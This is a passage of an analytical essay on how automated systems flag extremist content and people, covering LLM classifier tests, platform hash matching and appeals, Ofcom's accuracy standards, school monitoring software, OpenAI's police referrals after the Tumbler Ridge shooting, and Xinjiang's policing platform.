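| Llama 3.3 | 587 | 225 | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 | 221 | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 | 195 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 195 | 150 | 77% |

The last two models are newer and less than half the size of the first two. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, unconfirmed flags fell from 298 to 120, while confirmed flags fell only from 221 to 195. The newer models may have missed more real extremism, but nobody checked the documents that none of them flagged.

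Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that both Gemma 4 and the checker had flagged, ten for each of three definitions. She judged ten of the 30 to be extremist and six to be hate speech without an extremist narrative. Of the ten texts flagged under the British definition, she judged five to be extremist.

Only about one document in 2,000 was extremist or hateful, so a classifier could be wrong in half of its flags and still wrongly flag very few documents. If half of the confirmed flags were right, Gemma 4 wrongly flagged about 120 documents out of 200,000, a specificity of 99.94%. At QinetiQ's error rate, it would have wrongly flagged 10,000. The comparison is rough, because most of the web is nothing like extremism and ten texts are a tiny sample, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The models were also small enough to run on one or two processors,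 so the strongest current systems would probably do better.

#### Reading coded language

Extremists also use slang that outsiders misread. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Llama 3.3 took "going ER" to mean extreme emotional distress, but the phrase means carrying out an attack like that of Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014.

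Without context, 44.7% of the model's definitions of incel slang were correct, compared with 90.3% when it saw ten posts that used the word. But when models had to decide whether a word was the group's slang, examples made most of them catch more real slang and also mislabel more ordinary words. Seeing more of what someone writes may help a model interpret a threat but also make it more likely to flag harmless writing.

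### News, counter-speech and biased errors

Of the 30 texts Mattheis read, four were news stories about extremists or terrorists. Another argued against extremism and polarization, but the models still flagged it. These mistakes are the most likely to harm journalists and people who do prevention work.

The instructions may have caused some of the false positives. Nikolaev and Mattheis told the models to ignore a document's source and author, which often show that a violent passage comes from a newspaper. A platform could supply that information. Mattheis's categories didn't include satire or academic research, so her sample gives no error rate for either.

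It is harder to say which groups the errors affect. QinetiQ's team included Muslim campaigners against violence so that the classifier would not learn to treat any mention of Islam as a warning sign. But the team gave no separate error rate for the campaigners, so nobody can tell whether this worked. The roughly 41 wrong flags might have fallen mostly on extremists, or many might have fallen on people who campaign against terrorism.

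In 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou reported that large language models associated Muslims with violence, which is a reason to check whether AI classifiers wrongly flag Muslims' posts. Models have changed a great deal since then, and associations in the text a model writes don't show how often it makes that error. The test on web documents can't answer the question, because its 30 texts included no jihadist material, only one news story about it. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may already have removed most such content.

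Four of the 30 texts were political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking West, and Mattheis could not tell whether they were extremist without local knowledge. A company can't calculate an error rate for kinds of text its experts can't label, so it may end up with good figures only for the languages and regions they know.

Comparing slang detection scores between groups can mislead. The best model had an F1 score of 80.0% on incel slang and 64.4% on Stormfront slang. F1 combines the share of real slang caught with the share of flags that are correct, and it tends to be lower when the target is rarer. Real slang made up 46% of the incel test words but 13% of the Stormfront ones, so part of the gap may come from the test rather than the model.

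None of the studies of QinetiQ's system, identity fusion, incel recruitment or web documents reports error rates by dialect. Dialect could matter a lot for the incel program, which relies on automatic hostility scores. If the software rates some young people's everyday slang as aggressive, their risk scores will rise.

### Labels and later violence

A content classifier's ground truth is usually its labellers' opinions, so it matters who the labellers are. QinetiQ's were three colleagues, and Mattheis was the only person who judged the web documents. *FASCIST-O-METER* (Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues, 2025) used crowd workers to label 1,000 posts from two far-right forums as neo-fascist or not. A program that learned to copy those workers perfectly would also copy their mistakes. It would have learned to separate neo-fascist posts from other posts on far-right forums, which would not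 prepare it to assess Leo's homework.

This may be good enough for flagging content, since a platform mainly wants to apply its rules as a careful human would. But flagging a person implies something about what they might do, and none of these programs has been tested on predicting violence.

Iron March, one of those two forums, could provide a first test. It closed in 2017, somebody leaked its whole database two years later, and researchers have linked it to more than 100 hate crimes. A team could run a current classifier on members' posts up to a chosen date and see how highly it ranks members later convicted of violence compared with everyone else on the forum. The model's training data might include the famous cases, so the team would have to remove names and give most weight to obscure cases. The team would still learn little about fifteen-year-olds outside the forum, but it could count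 false positives among people who talked like extremists and never hurt anyone.

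## Automated removal of extremist content on platforms

The classifiers in those tests worked on famous quotations, forum archives and samples of the web. Platforms run theirs on new posts, and users can usually appeal removals. Successful appeals give a rough count of mistakes, which Prevent's records don't.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose Leo uploads part of a video that the mass shooter he admires filmed during the attack. The platform first checks the clip's hash against a list of hashes of known terrorist material. Many companies share such a list through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds the hash so that others can search for copies on their own services without anyone sharing the video itself. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

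According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), members added about 123,500 hashes that year, and GIFCT activated its emergency procedure for attacks and similar incidents 14 times. The report lists TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic among the seven companies that joined in 2025.

If Leo's clip matches nothing, a classifier scores it. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes a mixture of machine learning models, heuristics (rules of thumb written into the software) and large language models. Platforms commonly remove items with very high scores automatically, send doubtful ones to human reviewers, and leave the rest alone unless a user complains. Since June 2022, a European Union regulation has also allowed national authorities to order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour.

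The platform should then tell Leo what it removed and why, and he can ask it to reconsider. Users in the EU who lose that appeal can go to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes with Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube if the platform removed the post or suspended the account in the past six months (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

### Why matching and classifying make different mistakes

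An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms mostly use "perceptual" hashes for images. The software might shrink a picture to a small grey grid and record the pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. A slightly cropped copy produces nearly the same string. Two strings match if they differ in, say, 30 places or fewer. Allowing more differences would catch more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures that look alike.

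Such accidents are rare. The bigger danger is that somebody puts the wrong file on the list. Suppose a GIFCT member mistakes a news clip for propaganda and adds its hash, and people upload the clip 5,000 times across several platforms. The software could wrongly remove all 5,000 copies while working perfectly. A test on random files would probably never reveal the problem, but deleting one entry would fix it.

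If a classifier with 99.9% specificity checks five million harmless posts, it will wrongly flag about 5,000 of them. Each mistake involves a different post, so restoring one does nothing for the others. The mistakes are also likely to affect people who write about terrorism or use language the classifier handles poorly.

Outsiders can't easily judge how many entries in the shared list are wrong. One respondent to a British consultation cited "multiple cases of inaccurate classifications and false positives" in outside databases such as GIFCT's, according to *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that GIFCT has reviewed its criteria for adding material and planned to introduce researchers' recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. An audit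 of a random sample of entries would be more informative than either the complaint or the planned changes, and it should take fairly little work because the reviewers could look at each file.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

The largest set of appeal figures comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and hear complaints. By February 2026, users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

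These totals cover every kind of rule, from spam to nudity, so the 30% reversal rate isn't specific to terrorist content. The rate for terrorist content could be lower, because many removals are copies of well-known propaganda, or higher, because so much news coverage resembles propaganda.

The EU's terrorist content regulation requires more specific figures from platforms that act against such content. They must publish how many items they removed and restored, and how many complaints they received. But each company defines its own counts, and *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, a dataset compiled from the reports, warns that the figures aren't comparable between publishers. Reports under the Digital Services Act have similar problems. Meta (2025) notes that some of the data in its Facebook report could not be separated from data for its other services. Platforms published their first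 reports in a common format only in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

The Act also requires platforms to report the error rates of their automated systems. The largest platforms must break down accuracy by language, but only for the official languages of EU member states. A platform can therefore comply without publishing an error rate for Arabic, the language with the strongest evidence of wrongful removal.

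A platform can have a low reinstatement rate even if it has removed many posts by mistake. Suppose it removes a million posts as terrorist content, users appeal 5% of the removals (50,000), and it restores 30% of those (15,000). The platform could truthfully announce that it had reversed only 1.5% of its removals. But if 10% of the removals were mistakes, 85,000 lawful posts would still be missing.

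The 30% doesn't measure the error rate either, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. To estimate the error rate properly, the platform would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of removals, including those nobody contested.

Many people with a good case never appeal. Some don't think one post is worth the trouble. Others have lost the account they would need to file an appeal, or are afraid to argue with a company about whether they support terrorism. In a war, the person who filmed an atrocity may be in prison or dead by the time the platform deletes the video.

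Even a fair appeal only checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If a rule is too broad, reviewers will uphold removals that should never have happened, and the low reinstatement rate will make the system look accurate.

### Who loses their posts

The best-known example of wrongful removal is the loss of evidence from Syria. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and channels that documented the civil war soon lost footage or disappeared. The videos showed killings, weapons and armed groups, as propaganda does, but activists and journalists had uploaded many of them to record possible war crimes. YouTube restored some of the material after complaints from the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, and others.

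This case shows that an appeal can work, but that success depends heavily on somebody noticing the removal. The Archive knew what was missing because it had been keeping records. An uploader without such an ally might never have got a video back. The EU regulation now requires companies to keep removed terrorist content for six months in case of a review or investigation, but most war crimes cases take much longer than that.

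The Syrian case provides little evidence of how errors are distributed between groups, because nobody compared it with footage of another war. A 2022 study that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility compared the company's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and had left up too much rule-breaking content in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

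The consultants found no evidence that Meta had intended this. They had access to internal data that outside researchers rarely see, so their findings are stronger evidence than a collection of complaints. But they studied a few weeks of one conflict and several of Meta's rules, so their results don't give an error rate for terrorist content in general. Meta later built a Hebrew classifier, which would help it catch more abuse in Hebrew but would not restore any Arabic posts.

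The dispute over the word "shaheed" was about Meta's rule itself. The Arabic word is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident or a bombing, and it is a common name. When a user applied it to anyone on Meta's list of dangerous people, the company treated it as praise and removed the post. In March 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that the company funds to review its decisions, found that this restricted speech far more than necessary. The Board said the word probably led to more removals than any other on Meta's platforms.

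The Board recommended removing posts that used "shaheed" only when they contained a clearer sign of support for violence, such as a picture of weapons, or broke another rule. Meta agreed that summer to stop removing the word automatically. Until then, a classifier that found every forbidden use of the word would have scored 100% in a test while deleting news reports and condolences, and improving a classifier's accuracy would have led it to delete more of them.

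In January 2025 Meta announced broader changes, saying that one or two of every ten removals across all its rules might have been mistakes. It would stop searching automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them, but would keep searching for the most serious ones, including terrorism. People wrongly flagged as terrorist sympathizers therefore gained less from this change than most other users. Meta also promised to require more certainty before removing anything, which may have helped them, but no one can check this without error rates for Arabic.

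A 2025 report by FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The report draws on interviews with 62 practitioners and experts, including police and others who apply the terrorist content regulation. Such interviews can identify a pattern but can't measure its extent. FRA also relied heavily on examples from Meta, so the report is weaker evidence about other platforms.

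### Britain's accuracy standards

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain is trying to set minimum standards of accuracy for software that detects terrorist content. Ofcom believes no other regulator has attempted this. Once Ofcom has accredited a product, it can issue a "Technology Notice" ordering a platform to use it. For terrorism, a notice can cover only content that people communicate publicly.

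The government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) Ofcom's draft from that May, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), had set out how the standards would work. Under the draft, a developer answers questions about its product's technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintenance. Each answer earns five points if the evidence is "robust and comprehensive", one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or seems misleading. The product needs at least 80% of the available points for performance metrics, 40% for every other objective, and 60% for each of the four areas and overall.

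The 80% pass mark applies to the developer's documentation. Developers have to test and report the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it. A product that wrongly flags one harmless post in 100 and another that wrongly flags one in 100,000 could both pass if their developers documented the tests well and showed that the products suited their intended use. If there were five questions on performance metrics, a developer could also pass with full marks on four and a zero on the fifth.

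There is a case for accrediting products without setting a maximum error rate, because the tolerable rate depends on how much terrorist content a service has and what happens after a flag, and Ofcom knows neither at that stage. Ofcom says it would consider the false positive rate later, before ordering a particular platform to use the product, but the evidence for that rate will come largely from the company selling it.

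Ofcom considered having products in each category tested independently on the same data, but decided not to include this in the standards. The National Crime Agency wanted test data to have an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal material. Ofcom replied that if developers ran such tests themselves, there would be no straightforward way to know whether they had done so honestly. That is a good argument for independent testing, which Ofcom may still consider before issuing a notice.

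Many objections concerned rights. Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society, the Open Rights Group and X all wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. Ofcom says the assessment should wait until it knows which platform would use the software, which seems reasonable as long as it always does one then. Respondents also feared that scanning would undermine end-to-end encryption. That concern applies much more to the rules on child abuse, which can cover private messages, than to those on terrorism.

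The consultation drew more than 800 responses, 782 of them linked to an Open Rights Group campaign, according to Digital Policy Alert. This suggests public concern, although the campaign responses don't represent hundreds of separate arguments.

Ofcom can't issue a notice until it has set up an accreditation process and products have passed it, and it accepts that suitable technology may not yet exist. Hash matching is likely to arrive sooner. In *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November, Ofcom recommended that service providers use it to detect terrorist content. According to a written statement by the minister Ian Murray, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Parliament has 40 days to object to the new codes of practice, which will come into force 21 days after Ofcom issues them.

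Baker (2026), who works for the Open Rights Group, objects that the recommendation covers even small file-sharing services. He expects that many of them will have to install the software, block British users, or ignore fines until Ofcom asks a court to block the service. If a small service leaves Britain, its users there lose everything on it, and counts of false positives will not include that loss.

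When Ofcom first proposed these measures, the lawyer Graham Smith raised a more basic objection. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Smith (2025) argues that software can assess only the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, whereas guilt often depends on facts found elsewhere. He also thinks users should be able to predict whether a post will be blocked. His complaint about vagueness was aimed mainly at proposals on fraud and other crimes, and matching posts against a list of known terrorist videos is much more predictable than using a classifier. The complaint may become more relevant to terrorism after spring 2027, when Ofcom plans to consult on automated detection of a wider range of harms.

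### From a removed post to a reported person

Many platforms give a user a "strike" for each violation and suspend the account after several, so wrongful flags on individual posts can add up to a suspension. Suppose a platform bans people after three strikes, its software wrongly flags 1% of lawful posts about terrorism, and nobody appeals. Someone who writes 20 such posts has about a one in 1,000 chance of a ban. A journalist who covers terrorism and writes 200 has about a one in three chance, which is hundreds of times higher even though the error rate per post is the same.

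Ofcom's November statement would make this step more common in Britain, because it also recommends that platforms sanction users who share illegal content. Some bans will be deserved, and a warning might help a boy like Leo. But a sanction based on several flags is unfair if those flags were wrong, and reviewers who see two earlier strikes may check the third less carefully.

A flag has much greater consequences if the platform tells the police. The EU's terrorist content regulation requires companies to promptly inform the authorities of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life, and the Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty for suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Companies can also report people voluntarily, as some AI companies do with their chatbot users.

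Leo can see that his post has gone, so he knows there is a decision to appeal. If he wins, the platform can restore the post and cancel the strike. But police may already have his name by then, and restoring the post doesn't remove it from their files. If the report led to a Prevent referral that officers closed within days, the record would normally stay on their database for six years, and quite possibly nobody would ever tell him about it.

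## Automated flagging of people in schools, chatbots and state systems

A platform can delete Leo's video without identifying him, but schools, chatbot companies and governments also run software that flags particular people, and someone then has to decide what to do about them. Most of these systems look for signs of violence or self-harm. A boy can be radicalized without showing either, so the systems' track record is only indirect evidence about screening for radicalization.

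### Monitoring software in schools

British schools use filtering software to block web pages and monitoring software to alert staff to what pupils search for or type. If Leo looks up the mass shooter's manifesto on a school computer, the filter may block the page and the monitoring software may alert the designated safeguarding lead. The lead can talk to Leo and his teachers before deciding whether to refer him to Prevent. The software therefore takes over the "notice" step of the official advice and leaves the "check" step to someone who knows him.

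Automated flagging in schools only works if somebody reads the alerts. In June 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "clearer national expectations" for how schools act on them, including that safeguarding leads and school leaders regularly consider them. In her letter, the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), she accepts that provision varies because schools buy from different companies. The letter gives no figures for how many alerts schools receive, how many concern extremism or how many turn out to be mistakes.

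In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which used monitoring software called Gaggle. The software scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts, and the company's reviewers look at flagged items before alerting the school. Over ten months Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

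About one alert in three was worth having, a far higher share than in the earlier worked examples on future attackers, mainly because Gaggle looks for fairly common problems such as self-harm, bullying and drug use. Suppose a school of 1,000 pupils searched only for extremism, and its software wrongly flagged one pupil in 200 each week. Over a 38-week school year, the safeguarding lead would receive 190 false alarms. If one pupil a year gave real cause for concern, the lead would probably have stopped reading alerts carefully long before that one arrived.

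The Lawrence figures don't show what the software missed. They also rely on the judgement of school staff, who could have dismissed a real problem or kept a file on a trivial one.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the school and the law. The Associated Press reported that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke she had made in an online chat. Officers questioned and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. The chief executive of Gaggle, which makes the software, said the school had not used it as intended, which was to help children before police become involved. But Tennessee requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, so staff had little discretion to treat the message as a bad joke. A British safeguarding lead has more discretion and can close the matter after one conversation.

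### The Tumbler Ridge flag

A chatbot company has no equivalent of a school's safeguarding lead. Its reviewers have probably never met the user and can't ask a teacher about him, although they may be able to read months of his private messages.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens conversations with ChatGPT. Its software includes classifiers, hash matching, lists of blocked terms and "reasoning models", which are language models that work through a problem before answering. Trained staff review flagged content along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the policy to tell them if it has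 given their name to the police.

The policy covers terrorism, but the test for calling the police is about violence. Leo could spend an evening asking ChatGPT about his conspiracy theory without coming close to meeting that test. A test based on violence spares reviewers many of the arguments about what counts as extremism, but they would also overlook most of the people Prevent is meant to identify.

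In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned her account.

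Police say Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured at least 25 on 10 February 2026. She was 18, and was found dead at the school where most of the victims were shot.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected the suspect's account about eight months before the attack. OpenAI told the Journal that it would have reported her only if her activity had posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its reviewers may have applied that test correctly if the goal was to identify imminent attacks, but if the goal was to identify anyone who would eventually attack someone, they missed her.

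Eight months is plenty of time for police to visit somebody, so requiring a threat to be imminent rules out some of the most useful warnings. But without that requirement, reviewers would have to decide which of the many people who write about shootings might carry one out next year. OpenAI said it also considers users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes a family.

#### What changed, and when

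OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting users before the attack. On 26 February 2026 Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had made the criteria more flexible "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

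The failure looks worse in one respect because OpenAI had adopted a rule that would have caught Van Rootselaar while there was apparently still time to act, but reviewers had already closed her case under the old one. The letter doesn't mention any review of earlier bans. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it should apply the new one to recent cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about. That would take much less work than screening everyone again.

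The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found her second account only after her name became public. A ban may be a reasonable penalty for breaking the rules, but it is a poor way to manage someone who might be dangerous, because the company can lose track of that person.

After the attack, O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. She also promised to keep working with the Canadian government on the referral criteria. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town (Fortune, 2026).

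#### Would a report have stopped her?

As in the Southport case, someone had already noticed that something was wrong. Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to the Journal. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to keep guns away from her, or they might have filed it without acting. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, which may help establish which is more likely.

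According to coverage collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*, seven families have sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it knew the perpetrator was planning an attack. OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible and imminent planning. The meaning of the disputed messages seems much clearer after the massacre than it did in June 2025.

The best evidence on whether reviewers made an unreasonable decision would be the other accounts they handled that month. OpenAI could count how many of the users it banned for violence in 2025 would meet the new criteria. If there were only 20, the company could easily have reported them all, and failing to do so was a serious mistake. But if there were 20,000, OpenAI would be reporting a great many people to the police for writing thrillers or venting. The company has the records to make this count and could publish the total without identifying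 anyone.

### More than 200 reports to police

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement agencies. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't name the countries or agencies involved, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to an arrest or charge. It also didn't disclose how many users or conversations it had screened, which is needed to calculate how often it reports people.

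O'Leary refers to "hundreds of millions" of users. If there are 500 million, and OpenAI continues to make about 800 referrals a year, it reports about one user in 625,000 annually. In its record year, Prevent received about one referral for every 6,000 people in England and Wales, a rate roughly 100 times higher. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police seems very high, as one would expect from a test of imminent violence.

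The number is large by another measure. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 400 referrals in six months. It may therefore be volunteering information about users' conversations more often than governments formally ask for it. (The periods differ, and one request can cover several accounts.)

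OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to news reports of two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer on suspicion that he had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. He was released with an electronic tag on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was detained around 20 June. The case is an odd example because OpenAI must have referred him to the police before the quarter it was describing. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because they can show whether a conversation was a story, a joke or a plan.

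#### A guilty plea and a dropped case

A clearer case comes from Florida, where a man told ChatGPT that he would wait for his ex-girlfriend with flowers outside her gym, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He said he had bought three guns, and he sent his ex-girlfriend photographs of them and repeatedly called and texted her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to all three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A plea deal kept him out of prison, though he lost his job at an investment bank.

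According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), the report plausibly prevented harm. That seems right, although the man's plea doesn't prove that he would have shot the woman. He had named a victim, a place and a method, and his harassment gave police evidence they could check outside the chat. Few cases will be this easy to judge, and this one did not involve radicalization.

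According to Particle News, a news aggregator, a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. An elite French police unit arrested him in Strasbourg on 3 April and found no weapon in his home. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized against his will after his release from custody. The aggregator reports that the FBI detected the exchange and doesn't describe any role for OpenAI.

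Whether the Strasbourg case was a false positive depends on what the flag was for. Police found no evidence of a crime they could prosecute. But the man was apparently very ill, and a visit from a doctor might have served him better than an armed raid. Company statistics would count the case as a success if they recorded only arrests, and as a failure if they recorded only convictions.

#### The people who read the chats

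Human reviewers can also wrongly clear people the software has flagged. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit about a man whose account OpenAI deactivated after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The plaintiff says that staff reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although one conversation was titled "Violence list expansion" and the logs named people he was targeting. Police later arrested him, and he faced charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the reviewers overruled a correct flag.

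The reviewers may not have had much time. An earlier OpenAI policy, quoted by Noor Al-Sibai in Futurism, assigned this work to "a small team". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. For one woman, Sarah, the job had felt like reading other people's diaries. Wells reports in *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* that staff also raised concerns that the company was failing to alert police to plans for real violence.

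A small change in the software's flagging threshold can greatly change how many reviewers a company needs. Suppose the software flags one in 10,000 of a company's 500 million users each month, and a reviewer can properly assess 100 accounts a day. The company would need about 25 reviewers. If it lowered the threshold so that the software flagged one in 1,000, it would need 250. With only 25, each account would get a tenth of the attention, so lowering the threshold might cause the team to miss more dangerous people. Better models could do some of the first reading, but their mistakes would then have more influence on the final decision.

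#### Telling parents instead

OpenAI has also added responses that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

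If Leo's mother gets such an alert, she can ask him what he meant, as his safeguarding lead would. A mistake would lead to an awkward evening but no police record. However, the alert reaches only parents who have linked their accounts, and it wouldn't help if the parents were frightened of their child or hid what they knew, as Rudakubana's did.

Other changes affect all users, whatever their age or motive. ChatGPT will provide fewer details about past massacres and their perpetrators. This doesn't require guessing who is dangerous, so it creates no false positives in the usual sense. It slightly inconveniences every student and journalist instead, but they can at least see that they have been refused an answer.

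Outsiders may soon learn more about how OpenAI handles users' threats. Canada's AI safety institute has gained access to the company's protocols. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office lists a subpoena for its policies and training materials on users' threats since March 2024. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The outcomes of its referrals, including cases in which police found nothing, would be more useful than either.

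### Britain's online pilots

OpenAI reports people to the police when it thinks they may be about to hurt someone. The British government wants technology companies to report people much earlier.

Mahmood's letter accepts all of Anderson's recommendations, including one to use online activity to help find people for Prevent. The Home Office is running several pilots that combine "data, analytics and operational insight" to detect signs of risk on social media and other platforms. It is also working directly with technology companies to find people at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content and refer them to Prevent, so that they can get support before they commit an offence.

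The pilots aim to reach people who might go on to read or share illegal material, most of whom will never attack anyone. This group is also hard to define. A company can record that a user watched a banned video, but the pilots are meant to reach that person earlier, after perhaps 30 lawful videos that other users watched before moving on to banned ones. Some of those other users will have been researchers, and many will have lost interest in the material.

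There is a reasonable argument for trying automated flagging. Teachers rarely see what pupils do online at home, and Mahmood points out that police are arresting more children for terrorism offences, often for things they did online. If a referral got Leo a mentor before he downloaded a bomb-making manual, he might avoid prosecution and a criminal record.

The Home Office has not disclosed enough to judge whether the pilots achieve this. The letter doesn't name the companies, identify the signals they use, or state whether any AI is involved. It doesn't include an error rate or the numbers of people screened, flagged or referred. Nor does it explain who checks a flag before it becomes a referral, whether the company tells the user, or what happens to data about people who are examined but not referred.

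If companies referred one in 10,000 of the 10 million young users in the earlier example, Prevent would receive 1,000 more referrals, about a tenth of its current intake. If they referred one in 1,000, its workload would roughly double. A company that fears headlines like the ones after Tumbler Ridge has a strong incentive to choose the lower threshold for referral, because the police do the work of checking its referrals.

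A referral from a platform would also arrive with less context than one from a school. The company may know everything Leo has watched since he was 12 but not know about his family or even his real age. The government has announced a ban on social media for under-16s, and 11- to 15-year-olds are the largest group in Prevent's figures. Under-16s who stay on the platforms will often be pretending to be older, so police may open a file on someone who appears to be an adult but is actually a child.

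According to the letter, counter-terrorism police are also writing a policy and minimum standards for assessing the online activity of people who have already been referred. Such a policy would have been relevant to Rudakubana, whose school had a record of his searches that police did not obtain. This narrower use of online evidence raises fewer problems with false positives, because officers could compare what they find with what a teacher or parent has told them.

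The Home Office could evaluate the wider pilots by the share of referrals that panels adopt, without waiting to see who becomes a terrorist. It already publishes this share for each sector and could add technology companies. If panels adopted 25% of the companies' referrals, the software would be finding people whom professionals consider worth helping, whereas at 2% it would mostly be creating police records. To learn more about the rejected cases, officials would need police data they have not been able to see, but police have agreed to share an anonymized set by the end of 2026.

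### Xinjiang

The most extreme example of automated flagging comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-west China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. From about 2016, the authorities used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom police should investigate. It collected information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sent officers the names of people it flagged as suspicious.

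Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app flagged people to officers if they used certain foreign messaging services, avoided their neighbours, consumed unusual amounts of electricity or gave money to mosques enthusiastically. None of this needs sophisticated AI, and much of it could be done with a large database and a list of rules.

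Later in 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a collection of leaked Chinese government documents. According to one police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in part of southern Xinjiang in a single week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The Chinese government described the camps as vocational training centres that helped to prevent terrorism.

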